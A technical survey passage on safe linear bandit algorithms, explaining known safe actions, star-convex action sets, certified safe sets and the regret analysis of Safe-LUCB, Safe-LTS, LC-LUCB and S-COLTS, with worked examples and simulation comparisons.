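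| Spinal cord stimulation | Electrode pattern and current; settings the patient tolerates | Muscle control; pain or unwanted movement | The same patient; brief pain passes, injury may not | Limit on every trial | Two patients, 1,068 trials, three settings rated unsafe |
| Grid pricing | Discounts; unchanged prices | Useful shift in demand; load and voltage | Grid operator and customers; outages end, but equipment may need replacing | Limit over periods short enough to prevent damage | Motivation |
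| Robots and aircraft | Controller gains; a cautious existing controller | Performance; loss of control | Owner and people nearby; machines can often be repaired, people may not recover | Limit on every test near people or costly machines; otherwise a budget of failures | Hardware experiments, including a quadrotor |
| Notifications | Message strategy; the current one | Engagement; opt-outs | Users and company; users can opt in again | Limit on the total or average | Motivation |
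| Recommendations | Item to show; the current policy | Clicks; less viewing or fewer return visits | Mostly the company, sometimes a vulnerable user; depends on the item | Average for minor losses, per-round for serious harm | Motivation |

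## Why learning must start from a known safe action, and how the safe set grows

Most of the applications above start from a default that people already consider safe, such as the lowest dose, unchanged prices or an existing controller. A safe bandit algorithm needs such a default.

### The argument for a known safe action

The argument has three steps.

1. The limit holds in every round, including the first.
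2. Before the first round the learner has observed nothing, so it makes the same choice whatever the true cost parameter μ is.
3. That choice must therefore meet the limit under every μ that the learner's prior knowledge allows.

An action that passes this test is a known safe action. Pacchiano and colleagues say it is "absolutely necessary" to know one. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) similarly argue in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* that a learner without a known safe starting point cannot avoid unsafe choices in its first episode.

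Suppose exactly one of two actions is unsafe and the learner does not know which. However it divides its probability between them, it breaks the limit with probability at least one half in at least one of the two possible cases. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes an extreme version called the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one action has an unbounded positive reward, the other has an unbounded negative reward, and the learner can only guess.

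The permitted failure probability δ sometimes lets a learner start without a known safe action, but the learner still needs some prior knowledge about safety. For example, if it knows that at most one of 1,000 arms is unsafe, it can pick an arm uniformly at random and play it for the whole run, with a violation probability of at most 0.001.

Learning must still start from a known safe choice when the limit applies only to a policy's average cost. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses such a limit and assumes a strictly safe policy, because trying arbitrary policies could violate the constraint. If the action set changes from round to round, every set must contain a known safe action, since the next patient may be unable to take a default treatment that suited the last one.

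### Models with a built-in safe action

Some models have a safe action built in, so they only appear to avoid the need to start from one. This action is a dose of zero in Dragazis and Pacchiano, and the zero vector in both Amani and colleagues and Moradipari and colleagues.

Treating such an action as harmless is an assumption about the application. Suppose some patients have the harmful symptom even without the drug, at an unknown background rate b. To keep the cost linear, we can add a feature that always equals 1, with b as its coefficient. Giving no drug is then the action (1, 0, …, 0), which has cost b. As with any other default action, we must know beforehand that this cost is below τ.

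A dose of zero gives no information, so Dragazis and Pacchiano's algorithm starts learning from a cautious first dose. Suppose the mean cost at full dose is at most 1, the noise bound is 0.1, δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.2. The first dose can then have a response g(a) of up to about 0.15. For the patient in the earlier table, whose mean cost at full dose is 0.5, a learner that knew μ could choose a dose with a response of up to 0.25.

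Other kinds of prior knowledge can replace a known safe action. Liaw and Plaut mention methods that know the full constraint and methods that ask a mentor for help in risky situations. Methods that tolerate small violations can also start without a safe action, but they give up the strict guarantee.

### Safe trials must be informative

A safe action helps learning little if playing it reveals nothing about the alternatives. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner sees an input in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose an arbitrarily large amount. The reward for committing is positive at one familiar input and changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

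Suppose that every input lies at distance T from the familiar one, where T is the number of rounds. Committing might earn 1 in every round, or it might earn 1 − LT in every round. In the first case, a learner that never commits loses T in total. In the second, a learner that commits even once loses at least LT − 1. No algorithm can therefore guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, although abstaining is always safe.

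Pacchiano and colleagues point out that the same difficulty makes the per-round problem unsolvable for unrelated arms. For example, the cost limit might be 0.5, and a known safe arm might have mean reward 0.1. A second arm has mean reward 0.7 and a mean cost of either 0.2 or 0.9. The learner's data look the same in both cases until it plays the second arm.

If the cost is 0.9, a safe learner may play the second arm at some point in the run with probability at most δ. Since the learner cannot tell the cases apart, the same bound applies when the cost is 0.2. So with probability at least 1 − δ, it never tries the better arm and loses 0.6 in every round, or 600 over 1,000 rounds.

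A linear model alone does not solve this. We can represent K unrelated arms as the vectors (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, …, 0) and so on, which makes their rewards and costs linear, but playing one vector still gives no information about the others. The learner needs actions in between, such as (0.9, 0.1, 0, …, 0), that combine a large share of a safe arm with a small share of an unknown one.

### Star-convex action sets and holes

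Star-convexity guarantees that these intermediate actions exist. An action set is star-convex around x₀ if, for every action x in the set, it also contains

(1 − γ)x₀ + γx for every γ between 0 and 1.

Every convex set that contains x₀ has this property. Some non-convex sets also have it, such as the set of treatments that use any dose of drug A or any dose of drug B but never both. That set consists of two line segments that meet at zero, and it is not convex because it excludes combinations of the drugs.

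The intermediate action has the same mean cost as a lottery that picks x with probability γ and x₀ otherwise, so the earlier formula for lotteries applies. If the learner knows that x costs at most C, where C > τ, it can safely use any weight γ up to

(τ − c₀) / (C − c₀).

After playing the mixture, the learner can subtract (1 − γ)c₀ from the observed cost and divide by γ to get a noisy measurement of the cost of x. It can therefore find out whether x is safe before playing it in full.

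A hole in the action set can make a good action unreachable. In the running example, suppose the only available actions are the points on the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and the isolated point (0.7, −1). The isolated point is safe, with a mean cost of 0.075 and a mean reward of 0.40. The best safe action on the segment is (0.2, 0), with a reward of 0.18.

Playing on the segment gives information only about the first coordinate of μ. Even if the learner knows that this coordinate is exactly 0.55, the bound ‖μ‖ ≤ 1 still allows the second to be about −0.835, in which case the cost of (0.7, −1) would be 1.22. The learner can never rule this out, so it loses at least 0.22 in every round.

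*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example of a safe set that is not star-convex. A car approaching an intersection can slow down to let another car pass or accelerate to merge ahead of it, but collision avoidance rules out the options in between.

Roknilamouki and colleagues prove a low regret bound under the Local Point Assumption, a two-part condition that differs from star-convexity. So Shi and colleagues, who cite an earlier counterexample, go too far in describing star-convexity as required for safe algorithms with low regret.

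- All feature vectors within a small distance of the known safe one must be available. (In their model the feature vectors lie in a common plane, so this applies within the plane.) The learner can then collect data in every relevant direction without going far.
- For any safe action whose cost is close to the limit, the nearby part of the path back to the safe action must also be available. The learner can then play a slightly less costly version of an action that it cannot yet certify.

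The set can have any shape elsewhere. Neither condition implies the other. For example, the two-drug set is star-convex but does not contain a full disc around zero.

In the example with the hole, adding all actions within 0.1 of the origin would let the learner certify (0.7, −1) across the gap. But with the values from the earlier confidence-set example (R = 0.1, λ = S = 1, δ = 0.01), random play at distance 0.1 would take about 600,000 rounds, because short actions give little information about the cost of a long one. If the whole path is available, the learner can play longer actions as it becomes more certain.

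A larger set of known safe actions can also replace the path. According to *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), the starting set needs to grow only linearly with the dimension d when the constraints are linear. Actions in d independent directions are enough to learn every coordinate of μ.

If the cost is linear, every point on the straight line from x₀ to a safe action meets the limit, because the cost changes at a constant rate between two values within the limit. A curved cost can rise above the limit between two safe actions, which can split the safe set into separate regions. *BOATS* (2024), which applies Bayesian optimisation to thermoacoustic control, reports a test of SafeOpt with safe regions from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. SafeOpt started in the lower region and could not reach the best point, at 14.

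Safe Bayesian optimisation therefore often aims only for the best point it can reach. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the reachable set by repeatedly expanding the safe set from its starting point. The robotics method *GoSafe* (2021) looks for separate safe areas, but first finds backup policies that can keep the robot safe. A backup controller can take over during a robot test because the test unfolds over time, whereas a bandit learner sees the cost of a round only after it has acted.

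### Deriving the certified safe set

At the start of round t, the confidence set for μ is an ellipsoid around the estimate μ̂_t. The learner certifies an action if its cost is at most τ for every vector v in the ellipsoid. It does not have to check each v separately, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

⟨x, v⟩ = ⟨x, μ̂_t⟩ + ⟨x, v − μ̂_t⟩ ≤ ⟨x, μ̂_t⟩ + β_t w_t(x).

As before, the width w_t(x) is small when the learner has plenty of data in the direction of x. The vector v = μ̂_t + β_t V_t⁻¹x / w_t(x) lies in the ellipsoid and turns the inequality into an equality, so the bound is exact. The certified safe set is therefore

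{ x : ⟨x, μ̂_t⟩ + β_t w_t(x) ≤ τ },

where x ranges over the available actions.

The proof that these actions are safe is short. If the confidence set is right, the true μ is one of the vectors v. Any certified action then satisfies

⟨x, μ⟩ ≤ ⟨x, μ̂_t⟩ + β_t w_t(x) ≤ τ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence sets contain the true parameters in all rounds simultaneously, so every action certified during the run is safe.

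The certified set leaves out some safe actions. The estimated cost can exceed the true cost by up to β_t w_t(x), so the learner is sure to certify x only when

⟨x, μ⟩ + 2β_t w_t(x) ≤ τ.

An action below the limit meets this condition once the learner has enough data in its direction. An action exactly at the limit never does, but the learner can come closer and closer to it.

The formula can also exclude an action that it certified earlier, because β_t keeps growing slowly even when the learner has no new data in that direction. The learner can keep such an action in the safe set, since the earlier confidence set is still valid.

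### How the set grows in the running example

At the start, the learner in the running example has only the bound ‖μ‖ ≤ 1 and the limit τ = 0.11. An action's cost is at most its length, so every action in the disc of radius 0.11 around the origin is safe. The best safe action, (0.764, −1), has length 1.26, more than eleven times that radius. Its mean reward is 0.457, while the highest mean reward in the disc is about 0.10.

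(With the values used above, the general formula gives a slightly smaller starting radius of 0.084, because β₁ already includes an allowance for noise. The learner can use whichever certificate reaches further.)

Suppose the learner keeps playing (0.1, 0), which is inside the disc. The table shows how far the certified set extends along each axis if the estimates equal their average values.

| Plays of (0.1, 0) | To the right | To the left | Up | Down |
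|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| True safe set | 0.20 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |

The data extend the set only along the horizontal axis, and much faster to the left than to the right. Moving right increases the cost, so the set approaches the limit at 0.20 slowly. Moving left reduces the cost, and once the learner is confident of this, it can go to the edge of the square.

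To reach the best safe action, the learner has to explore downwards. About 1,300 plays of (0, −0.1) are enough to certify (0, −1). A single play of (0, −1) then gives as much information about the vertical direction as 100 plays of (0, −0.1). The action (0, −1) also has a mean cost of −0.31, which is 0.42 below the limit, so the learner has room to increase the first coordinate and approach (0.764, −1). Moving down lowers the reward at first, so whether a learner tries it depends on how its algorithm chooses actions from the certified set.

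### Why a default with little margin is a poor starting point

If x₀ is not the zero vector but its cost c₀ is known, we can measure every action from x₀. The limit becomes

⟨x − x₀, μ⟩ ≤ τ − c₀.

Roknilamouki and colleagues note that this is an equivalent problem in which the safe action has zero cost and the limit equals the margin. If ‖μ‖ ≤ S, the learner can start with all actions within (τ − c₀)/S of x₀.

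A small margin therefore limits how much weight the learner can give an unknown action, so each observation reveals less about that action. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 and the limit is 0.5. With a default that costs 0.4, the learner can give an unknown action a weight of at most 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. Dividing the observation by this weight multiplies the noise by 6, so the learner needs 36 times as many observations as it would if it could play the action directly. With a default that costs 0.49, the largest weight is about 0.02, and the learner needs about 2,600 times as many.

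If the margin is zero and the learner does not know which directions reduce the cost, it cannot leave x₀, so c₀ must be strictly below τ.

The margin continues to matter as the certified set grows. Pacchiano and colleagues consider mixtures that give weight γ to the best safe action x⋆ and the rest to x₀. The pessimistic cost of such a mixture is at most

(1 − γ)c₀ + γ(τ + 2β_t w_t(x⋆)).

Setting this equal to τ shows that the learner can certify a weight of at least

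γ = (τ − c₀) / (τ − c₀ + 2β_t w_t(x⋆)).

When the uncertainty term 2β_t w_t(x⋆) is 0.1, a margin of 0.1 lets the learner go at least halfway to x⋆, while a margin of 0.01 guarantees only about 9% of the way. Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret that rises as the margin shrinks, so better algorithms cannot avoid this problem entirely.

Even a default with a large margin can be a poor choice if its reward is low. For example, giving no drug may leave plenty of room below the toxicity limit, but patients get no benefit while the learner stays close to that default.

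### When the default's cost and reward are unknown

A company with years of data on its current strategy may know both c₀ and r₀ well. Pacchiano and colleagues use the known cost c₀ instead of estimating μ in the direction of x₀. They estimate only the perpendicular part, so x₀ always stays in the certified set.

When the learner knows that x₀ is safe but not how far x₀ is from the limit, Pacchiano and colleagues have it play only x₀ at first. It uses the observations to estimate the margin τ − c₀ and the possible gain in reward, 1 − r₀ (mean rewards are at most 1). It then starts the main algorithm with these data and estimates μ in every direction, including that of x₀.

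The length of this period depends strongly on the margin. With a noise level of 0.1, about 35 plays are enough to measure a margin of 0.11 to within half its size with 99 per cent confidence. For a margin of 0.01, the learner needs about 4,200. In general, the regret from this period is at most of order

log(T/δ) · max( (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)², 1/(1 − r₀) ).

The first term in the maximum comes from measuring the margin, which takes on the order of 1/(τ − c₀)² plays, each with a loss of at most 1 − r₀. The second comes from measuring 1 − r₀ in the same way. All these plays are safe, but they give the learner information about μ only in the direction of x₀.

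## Optimistic about reward, cautious about cost: the main algorithms

In each round, the learner must choose an action from the certified safe set. The obvious rule is to apply ordinary UCB within this set, playing the action with the highest optimistic reward. Moradipari and colleagues call this rule Naive Safe-LUCB. It respects the limit whenever the confidence sets are correct, but it can get stuck on a poor action.

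### Why ordinary optimism gets stuck

In the earlier example, a treatment can use any dose of drug A or any dose of drug B, but never both. Here the limit is τ = 0.2.

| Drug | Reward at full dose | Cost at full dose | Largest safe dose | Reward at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.6 |

Suppose the learner has data on drug A only. Its estimates of B's reward and cost are then both zero, with the same error bound β_t w_t(x). The largest dose of B it can certify has an error bound of 0.2, so the optimistic reward of that dose is also 0.2. Once the learner has enough data to tell that A's reward exceeds its cost, A's largest certified dose has an optimistic reward above 0.2. From then on the learner always plays A and loses at least 0.2 per round.

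In an ordinary bandit, uncertainty about B would make the learner try it. Here the same uncertainty also keeps the dose of B small, so it gives B no advantage.

To see which step of the usual proof fails, we can split the loss in round t into two terms:

⟨x⋆ − x_t, θ⟩ = (⟨x⋆, θ⟩ − ⟨x_t, θ̃_t⟩) + ⟨x_t, θ̃_t − θ⟩.

Here θ̃_t is the reward parameter the learner uses to choose x_t. In UCB, it is the vector in the confidence set that gives x_t the highest estimated reward.

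The second term is the amount by which the learner overestimates the reward of its own action. As in an ordinary bandit, it adds up to order √T over the run. The first term compares the true reward of x⋆ with the optimistic reward of x_t. The usual proof requires that this term is never positive, but in a safe bandit it can be, because x⋆ may lie outside the certified set. Amani and colleagues call the first term the regret of safety.

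In the drug example, the regret of safety stays near 0.2 per round. In the running example, the best reward in the initial certified disc is about 0.10. Even if the learner knew θ exactly, it would lose about 0.355 in the first round because it does not yet know which actions are safe.

### Safe-LUCB: random exploration first

Safe-LUCB, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, has two phases and keeps the regret of safety small by learning about costs before it tries to earn reward. It uses their model, in which the matrix B is known and the learner infers costs from observed losses.

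1. For T′ rounds, the learner plays random actions from a small set that is safe under every parameter of length at most S. These are the actions with ‖Bx‖ ≤ τ/S.
2. In the remaining rounds, it computes the certified safe set and plays the action in it with the lowest optimistic loss.

Random actions provide data in every direction. Let σ be the average amount of data per round in the direction that the random actions cover least. If the first phase is long enough, the smallest eigenvalue of V_t is then at least λ + σT′/2 with high probability. The error bound on the cost of any action is therefore at most

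β_T L‖B‖ / √(λ + σT′/2),

where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B can stretch a vector. This bound shrinks like 1/√T′, and the regret depends on how small it has to be.

Suppose first that the slack at the optimum, Δ, is positive. The learner is sure to certify x⋆ once twice the error bound is at most Δ, which gives

T′ = 8L²‖B‖²β_T² / (σΔ²) − 2λ/σ.

Since β_T² grows only logarithmically with T, so does the length of the first phase. Afterwards x⋆ is in the certified set in every round, so the regret of safety is never positive, and the usual proof gives a total regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the slack makes the first phase about four times as long. Amani and colleagues also note that if the learner keeps every action it certifies, T′ does not need to grow with T.

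If the slack is zero, no amount of data certifies x⋆. The learner can still play a version of x⋆ scaled towards zero, and the reward it gives up by scaling is proportional to the error bound. Ignoring constants and the usual √T term, the total regret is therefore about

T′ + T/√T′.

A longer first phase increases the first term and reduces the second. The table shows the trade-off for a million rounds.

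| Length of first phase, T′ | Regret while exploring | Regret of safety afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The two terms balance when T′ = T^(2/3), so the regret is also of order T^(2/3).

The constants can make the first phase much longer. We can adapt the formula of Amani and colleagues to the running example, with B as the identity and the earlier values R = 0.1, λ = S = 1 and δ = 0.01. For a million rounds, it gives a first phase of about 330,000 rounds. The random actions in the small disc have an average reward of zero, so the learner would lose about 150,000 units of reward before it started to optimise.

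Leaving out the first phase can be worse still. Amani and colleagues simulated 100,000 rounds of a two-dimensional problem with a cost limit of 0.9, in which the best safe action had a cost of about −2.26. After a first phase of 1,054 rounds, the certified set contained this action. Without that phase, the learner had still not certified it after 50,000 rounds. Naive optimism can therefore fail even when the best action's cost is far below the limit.

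### GSLUCB: estimating the slack while exploring

Safe-LUCB can use the shorter first phase only when given the slack or a positive lower bound on it. Otherwise, it has to treat the slack as zero and may explore far longer than necessary.

GSLUCB, a variant from the same paper, estimates the slack during the first phase. For each loss vector in the confidence set, it finds the action that would be the best safe one if that vector were the true one, and calculates that action's slack. The smallest of these values is a lower bound on the true slack. The learner recalculates T′ from this bound every round and stops exploring once it has explored for that long.

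Amani and colleagues tested GSLUCB on 20 random problems with positive slack, each with 15 arms in four dimensions. Its regret was much lower than Safe-LUCB's when Safe-LUCB assumed zero slack, and close to Safe-LUCB's when Safe-LUCB knew the slack. However, they did not prove a better regret bound for GSLUCB, so the worst-case rate is still T^(2/3). The lower bound on the slack is also hard to compute in general, and they implemented it only for a finite number of arms.

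### Safe-LTS: wider random perturbations

Moradipari and colleagues' algorithm, Safe-LTS, has no separate exploration phase. It uses measured costs and a convex action set that contains zero. In each round it does the following.

1. It estimates θ and μ by least squares and computes the certified safe set.
2. It draws a random vector η_t and perturbs the reward estimate, θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η_t.
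3. It plays the certified action with the highest reward under θ̃_t.

Apart from the certified set, the only difference from ordinary linear Thompson sampling is the size of the perturbation. Ordinarily, η_t has to extend at least 1 in any given direction with some fixed probability p. Safe-LTS requires it to extend at least

1 + 2LS/τ

with that probability. The proof shows where this number comes from. Write e = β_t w_t(x⋆) for the error bound on the reward and cost of the best safe action. Here x₀ and c₀ are zero, so the earlier formula for mixtures of x₀ and x⋆ shows that the learner can certify γx⋆ for

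γ = 1/(1 + 2e/τ).

In the running example, where τ = 0.11, the factor is 0.5 for an error bound of 0.055 and 0.91 for an error bound of 0.0055.

The learner maximises the sampled reward over the certified set, so the sampled reward of x_t is at least γ⟨x⋆, θ̃_t⟩. The choice is optimistic if this is at least ⟨x⋆, θ⟩, or equivalently if

⟨x⋆, θ̃_t⟩ ≥ (1 + 2e/τ) ⟨x⋆, θ⟩.

In the running example, the true reward of x⋆ is 0.457. With e = 0.055, the learner can certify half of x⋆, so the sampled reward of x⋆ has to be at least 0.914, twice the true reward. With e = 0.0055, it only has to be at least 0.503.

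It remains to check that the perturbation is large enough. The estimate ⟨x⋆, θ̂_t⟩ may be too low by e. The inequality also requires an excess of (2e/τ)⟨x⋆, θ⟩, which is at most 2eLS/τ because no reward exceeds LS. The perturbation therefore has to raise the estimate by at most

e · (1 + 2LS/τ).

But the perturbation changes the estimate by e times the component of η_t in a certain direction. The factor e cancels, leaving the condition on η_t. The argument therefore works however little data the learner has, whereas Safe-LUCB needs its first phase to guarantee a minimum amount of data in every direction.

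The cancellation fails in the model with a known matrix B because the error bound on the cost of x⋆ can be much larger than the bound on its reward. Moradipari and colleagues note that their proof does extend to the case where B is the identity.

Only some of the draws are optimistic, but they are enough to bound the regret. The proof bounds the first term of the loss by the average width of the actions that optimistic draws select, which introduces a factor of order 1/p. The resulting regret is of order d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors, the same as for Thompson sampling without a safety limit.

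The constant is larger, though, because the bound grows in proportion to 1 + 2LS/τ. In the running example, where L = √2 and S = 1, this factor is about 27. A learner that knew the reward of x⋆ could replace LS with 0.457, which would reduce the factor to about 9.

(The paper suggests a normal distribution whose variance is 1 + 2LS/τ. To keep the chance of an optimistic draw at about 16 per cent, the standard deviation has to be that large.)

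### How Safe-LTS performed in simulations

Moradipari and colleagues ran most of their simulations for 10,000 rounds on the four-dimensional cube [−1, 1]⁴, with random reward and cost parameters and a limit drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Averaged over 20 such problems, Safe-LTS had regret of the same order as ordinary Thompson sampling given the true safe set. This suggests the certified set grew quickly enough to avoid large losses.

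Over 30 problems, Safe-LTS also had lower average regret than Safe-LUCB and Naive Safe-LUCB. The regret of the two UCB algorithms varied strongly from one problem to the next, while that of Safe-LTS varied little. They made a further comparison with Safe-LUCB on the problem that serves here as the running example, to show the advantage of Safe-LTS when the limit binds. (Their appendix gives the second coordinate of μ as −0.31 instead of 0.31, but the limit binds in both versions.)

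They also tested an inflated UCB rule, which enlarges the confidence ellipsoid by the same factor, 1 + 2LS/τ. It often beat Safe-LTS on randomly generated problems. But on one two-dimensional problem with a limit of 0.0615, both the naive and inflated rules did badly, and the inflated rule's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds.

The wide perturbation is most useful early, when the certified set is small. Moradipari and colleagues therefore tried shrinking the required perturbation size steadily to zero over the run. This lowered regret in their simulation, but they have no proof that it works in general.

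### LC-LUCB: inflating the reward bound only

Pacchiano and colleagues showed that a UCB rule can achieve regret of order √T if it is more optimistic about rewards than it is pessimistic about costs. Their algorithm, LC-LUCB (Linear Constraint Linear UCB), allows the action set to change from round to round, as long as it is always star-convex around a known safe action x₀, which need not be zero.

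In each round, LC-LUCB computes the certified safe set with the usual cost bound and plays the certified action that maximises

⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ + α_r β_t w_t(x), where α_r = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀).

OPLB, their algorithm for the in-expectation limit, uses the same factor.

The proof again compares x_t with a safer version of x⋆. This time the full mixture formula applies, with weight γ on x⋆ and the rest on x₀:

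γ = (τ − c₀)/(τ − c₀ + 2e).

As before, e is the error bound on the cost of x⋆. Since c₀ is known, x₀ adds no error, and the error bound on the mixture is γe.

Let g be the amount by which the reward of x⋆ exceeds r₀. The mixture earns (1 − γ)g less than x⋆. On the other hand, the inflated bound overestimates the reward of the mixture by at least (α_r − 1)γe. The learner remains optimistic if the overestimate covers the loss:

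(α_r − 1)γe ≥ (1 − γ)g.

From the formula for γ, the ratio (1 − γ)/γ equals 2e/(τ − c₀). Substituting this cancels e once more and leaves

α_r ≥ 1 + 2g/(τ − c₀).

The learner does not know g, but rewards are at most 1, so g is at most 1 − r₀. Substituting 1 − r₀ for g gives the algorithm's α_r.

In the drug example, giving no drug has zero reward and zero cost, so α_r = 1 + 2/0.2 = 11. The largest certified dose of the untested drug B has an optimistic reward of 11 × 0.2 = 2.2. As the learner gathers data on drug A, A's score falls below 2.2 and the learner tries B.

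The factor depends on both the reward and the cost of the default. The table gives α_r for a limit of 0.3.

| Cost of the default, c₀ | r₀ = 0.6 | r₀ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 17 | 5 |

A high reward r₀ partly makes up for a small margin, because there is less to gain by leaving the default. The regret bound is

α_r β_T √(2Td log(1 + TL²/λ)),

so it grows in proportion to α_r. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, that learning becomes harder as the ratio (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) gets smaller. This must be a slip, since it contradicts the bound and the rest of the discussion.

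With several cost limits, the learner computes a pessimistic cost for each and certifies only actions that meet every limit. The factor α_r then depends on the default action's smallest margin, so a default that is well below nine limits but close to the tenth is a poor starting point.

### Theory and simulations compared

The bound for LC-LUCB is of order d√T, which is better than the bound for Safe-LTS by a factor of √d. It is compatible with the almost linear regret growth in the simulation where an inflated UCB rule failed, because a bound of order √T can be loose over a short run if its constant is large. For the problem in that simulation, α_r would be about 33. If the actions fill the square [−1, 1]², the bound after 10,000 rounds is roughly 35,000, while a learner that always played the zero action would have a regret of only about 3,500.

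Pacchiano and colleagues compared LC-LUCB with Safe-LTS in two experiments. In the first, the learner could play any point on ten line segments starting at the origin in ten-dimensional space. They ran it ten times at each of the cost limits 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS at every limit and kept its costs within the limit. With the vectors given in the paper, the action with the highest reward costs about 0.42, so only the 0.2 limit rules it out, and that limit was also the hardest case.

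In the second experiment, the actions filled a unit ball in five or ten dimensions, and the parameters and limits were random. LC-LUCB again had lower regret, averaged over ten runs. To make LC-LUCB's optimisation feasible, the researchers replaced the ball with line segments from zero to randomly chosen points on the ball's surface.

These results agree with those of Moradipari and colleagues, where the inflated UCB rule also did well on random problems. The results here do not show which method is better on difficult problems, because the inflated rule's failure appeared only on a particular problem.

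### Why optimistic choices are hard to compute

LC-LUCB needed an approximation because choosing its action is a hard optimisation problem. The difficulty comes from the term α_r β_t w_t(x) in the objective, not from the certified set, which is convex whenever the action set is. The width w_t is a convex function, so its value between two actions never exceeds the larger of their two values. Maximising such a function means comparing the extreme points of the set, and there may be a great many (a cube in 20 dimensions has more than a million corners).

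The problem is easy if the action set consists of finitely many segments that start at x₀. The certified actions on each segment also form a segment, and a convex function on a segment is highest at one of the segment's ends. In the drug example, the learner only has to compare no drug, the largest certified dose of A and the largest certified dose of B.

*Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2023) studies how to compute OPLB's lotteries. OPLB evaluates a lottery by its average action, so it can search for a single vector instead of a probability distribution. If the action set is a union of convex sets, a convex solver can handle the requirement that this vector be an average of available actions. When the parameters are known and there are m cost limits, some optimal lottery uses at most m + 1 actions, which extends the two-arm result for OPB.

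This simplification still leaves a convex function to maximise, and Afsharrad and colleagues then propose methods that only require solving convex problems. Their guarantee is for the in-expectation limit, but they note that algorithms for other versions of the constrained problem face the same computational obstacle.

Amani and colleagues avoid this obstacle with an older technique that replaces the confidence ellipsoid with a larger shape that has only 2d corners. In two dimensions, the ellipse becomes a stretched diamond with four corners. For any fixed action, the mean reward is linear in the parameter, so its highest value over the larger shape occurs at a corner. The learner can treat each corner in turn as the true parameter, find the best certified action for it, and keep the best result.

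This requires solving 2d convex problems per round. The larger shape needs a radius √d times that of the ellipsoid, which adds a factor of √d to the regret and removes UCB's theoretical advantage over Thompson sampling.

Safe-LTS solves only one convex problem per round, because its objective is linear once it has drawn θ̃_t. That problem still includes a curved constraint for each cost limit, to keep the action inside the certified set.

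### S-COLTS: perturb both estimates, then scale back

*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) removes the curved constraints from the optimisation. Its algorithm, S-COLTS, perturbs both the reward estimate and the cost estimates. When x₀ is the zero action, each round has four steps.

1. The learner draws a random vector ζ_t.
2. It adds β_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ_t to the reward estimate and subtracts the same vector from every cost estimate.
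3. It finds the action b_t that would be best if the perturbed estimates were true.
4. It multiplies b_t by the largest factor between 0 and 1 for which the result is in the certified safe set, and plays that action.

The constraints in step 3 are linear, so if linear inequalities also define the action set, the learner solves a linear program, for which fast software exists. In step 4, the learner searches for a single number.

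The action b_t may be unsafe, so the learner scales it back. In the running example, suppose b_t is (0.84, −1), with a true cost of 0.152 and a pessimistic cost estimate of 0.22. The limit is 0.11, so the learner multiplies b_t by 0.5 and plays (0.42, −0.5), which has a true cost of 0.076 and a reward of about 0.26. As the learner gathers more data, it has to scale back less.

The proof depends on using a single random vector for all the estimates. Suppose the confidence sets are correct and ζ_t extends at least 1 in the direction that corresponds to x⋆. Then the perturbed reward of x⋆ is at least its true reward, and every perturbed cost of x⋆ is at most its true cost, so x⋆ meets all the perturbed constraints. The probability that ζ_t extends this far does not depend on the number of cost limits.

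With independent perturbations, the reward and each of the m costs would all have to move far enough in the right direction by chance. For normal perturbations and nine limits, the worst-case probability of this is 0.16¹⁰, or about one in 100 million. Gangrade and Saligrama found that, with independent perturbations, the learner's chance of making a useful choice falls as the number of limits grows, but more slowly than this worst-case probability.

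If x₀ is not zero and its cost is unknown, the learner first plays x₀ until it can estimate the margin to within a factor of two. It then scales b_t back towards x₀. It plays x₀ again later whenever its error bound on x₀ is too large compared with the margin, because otherwise the perturbed problem might have no solution.

The main term of the regret is of order

(1 + g/(τ − c₀)) · d^(3/2)√T,

where g is again the reward advantage of x⋆ over x₀ and, with several limits, τ − c₀ stands for the smallest margin. S-COLTS does not need extra-wide perturbations, because x⋆ itself is usually available in the perturbed problem. The price of safety appears instead in the scaling step, which reduces the reward most when the margin is small. A related algorithm, E-COLTS, skips the scaling and accepts small violations.

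### Measured run times

Gangrade and Saligrama compared S-COLTS with Safe-LTS on a problem with nine dimensions and nine safety limits. They ran each algorithm 100 times for 50,000 rounds, using MATLAB's solvers for linear and conic programs. Safe-LTS took about 5.2 times as long per round, and S-COLTS had slightly lower median regret. Neither algorithm broke a limit in any run, although the permitted failure probability was 10 per cent.

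They did not time the UCB algorithms but expected them to take about 18 times as long as Safe-LTS, since the version with 2d corners solves 18 convex problems per round in nine dimensions. S-COLTS would then be more than 90 times as fast as this version of UCB, but that figure combines a measurement with an estimate.

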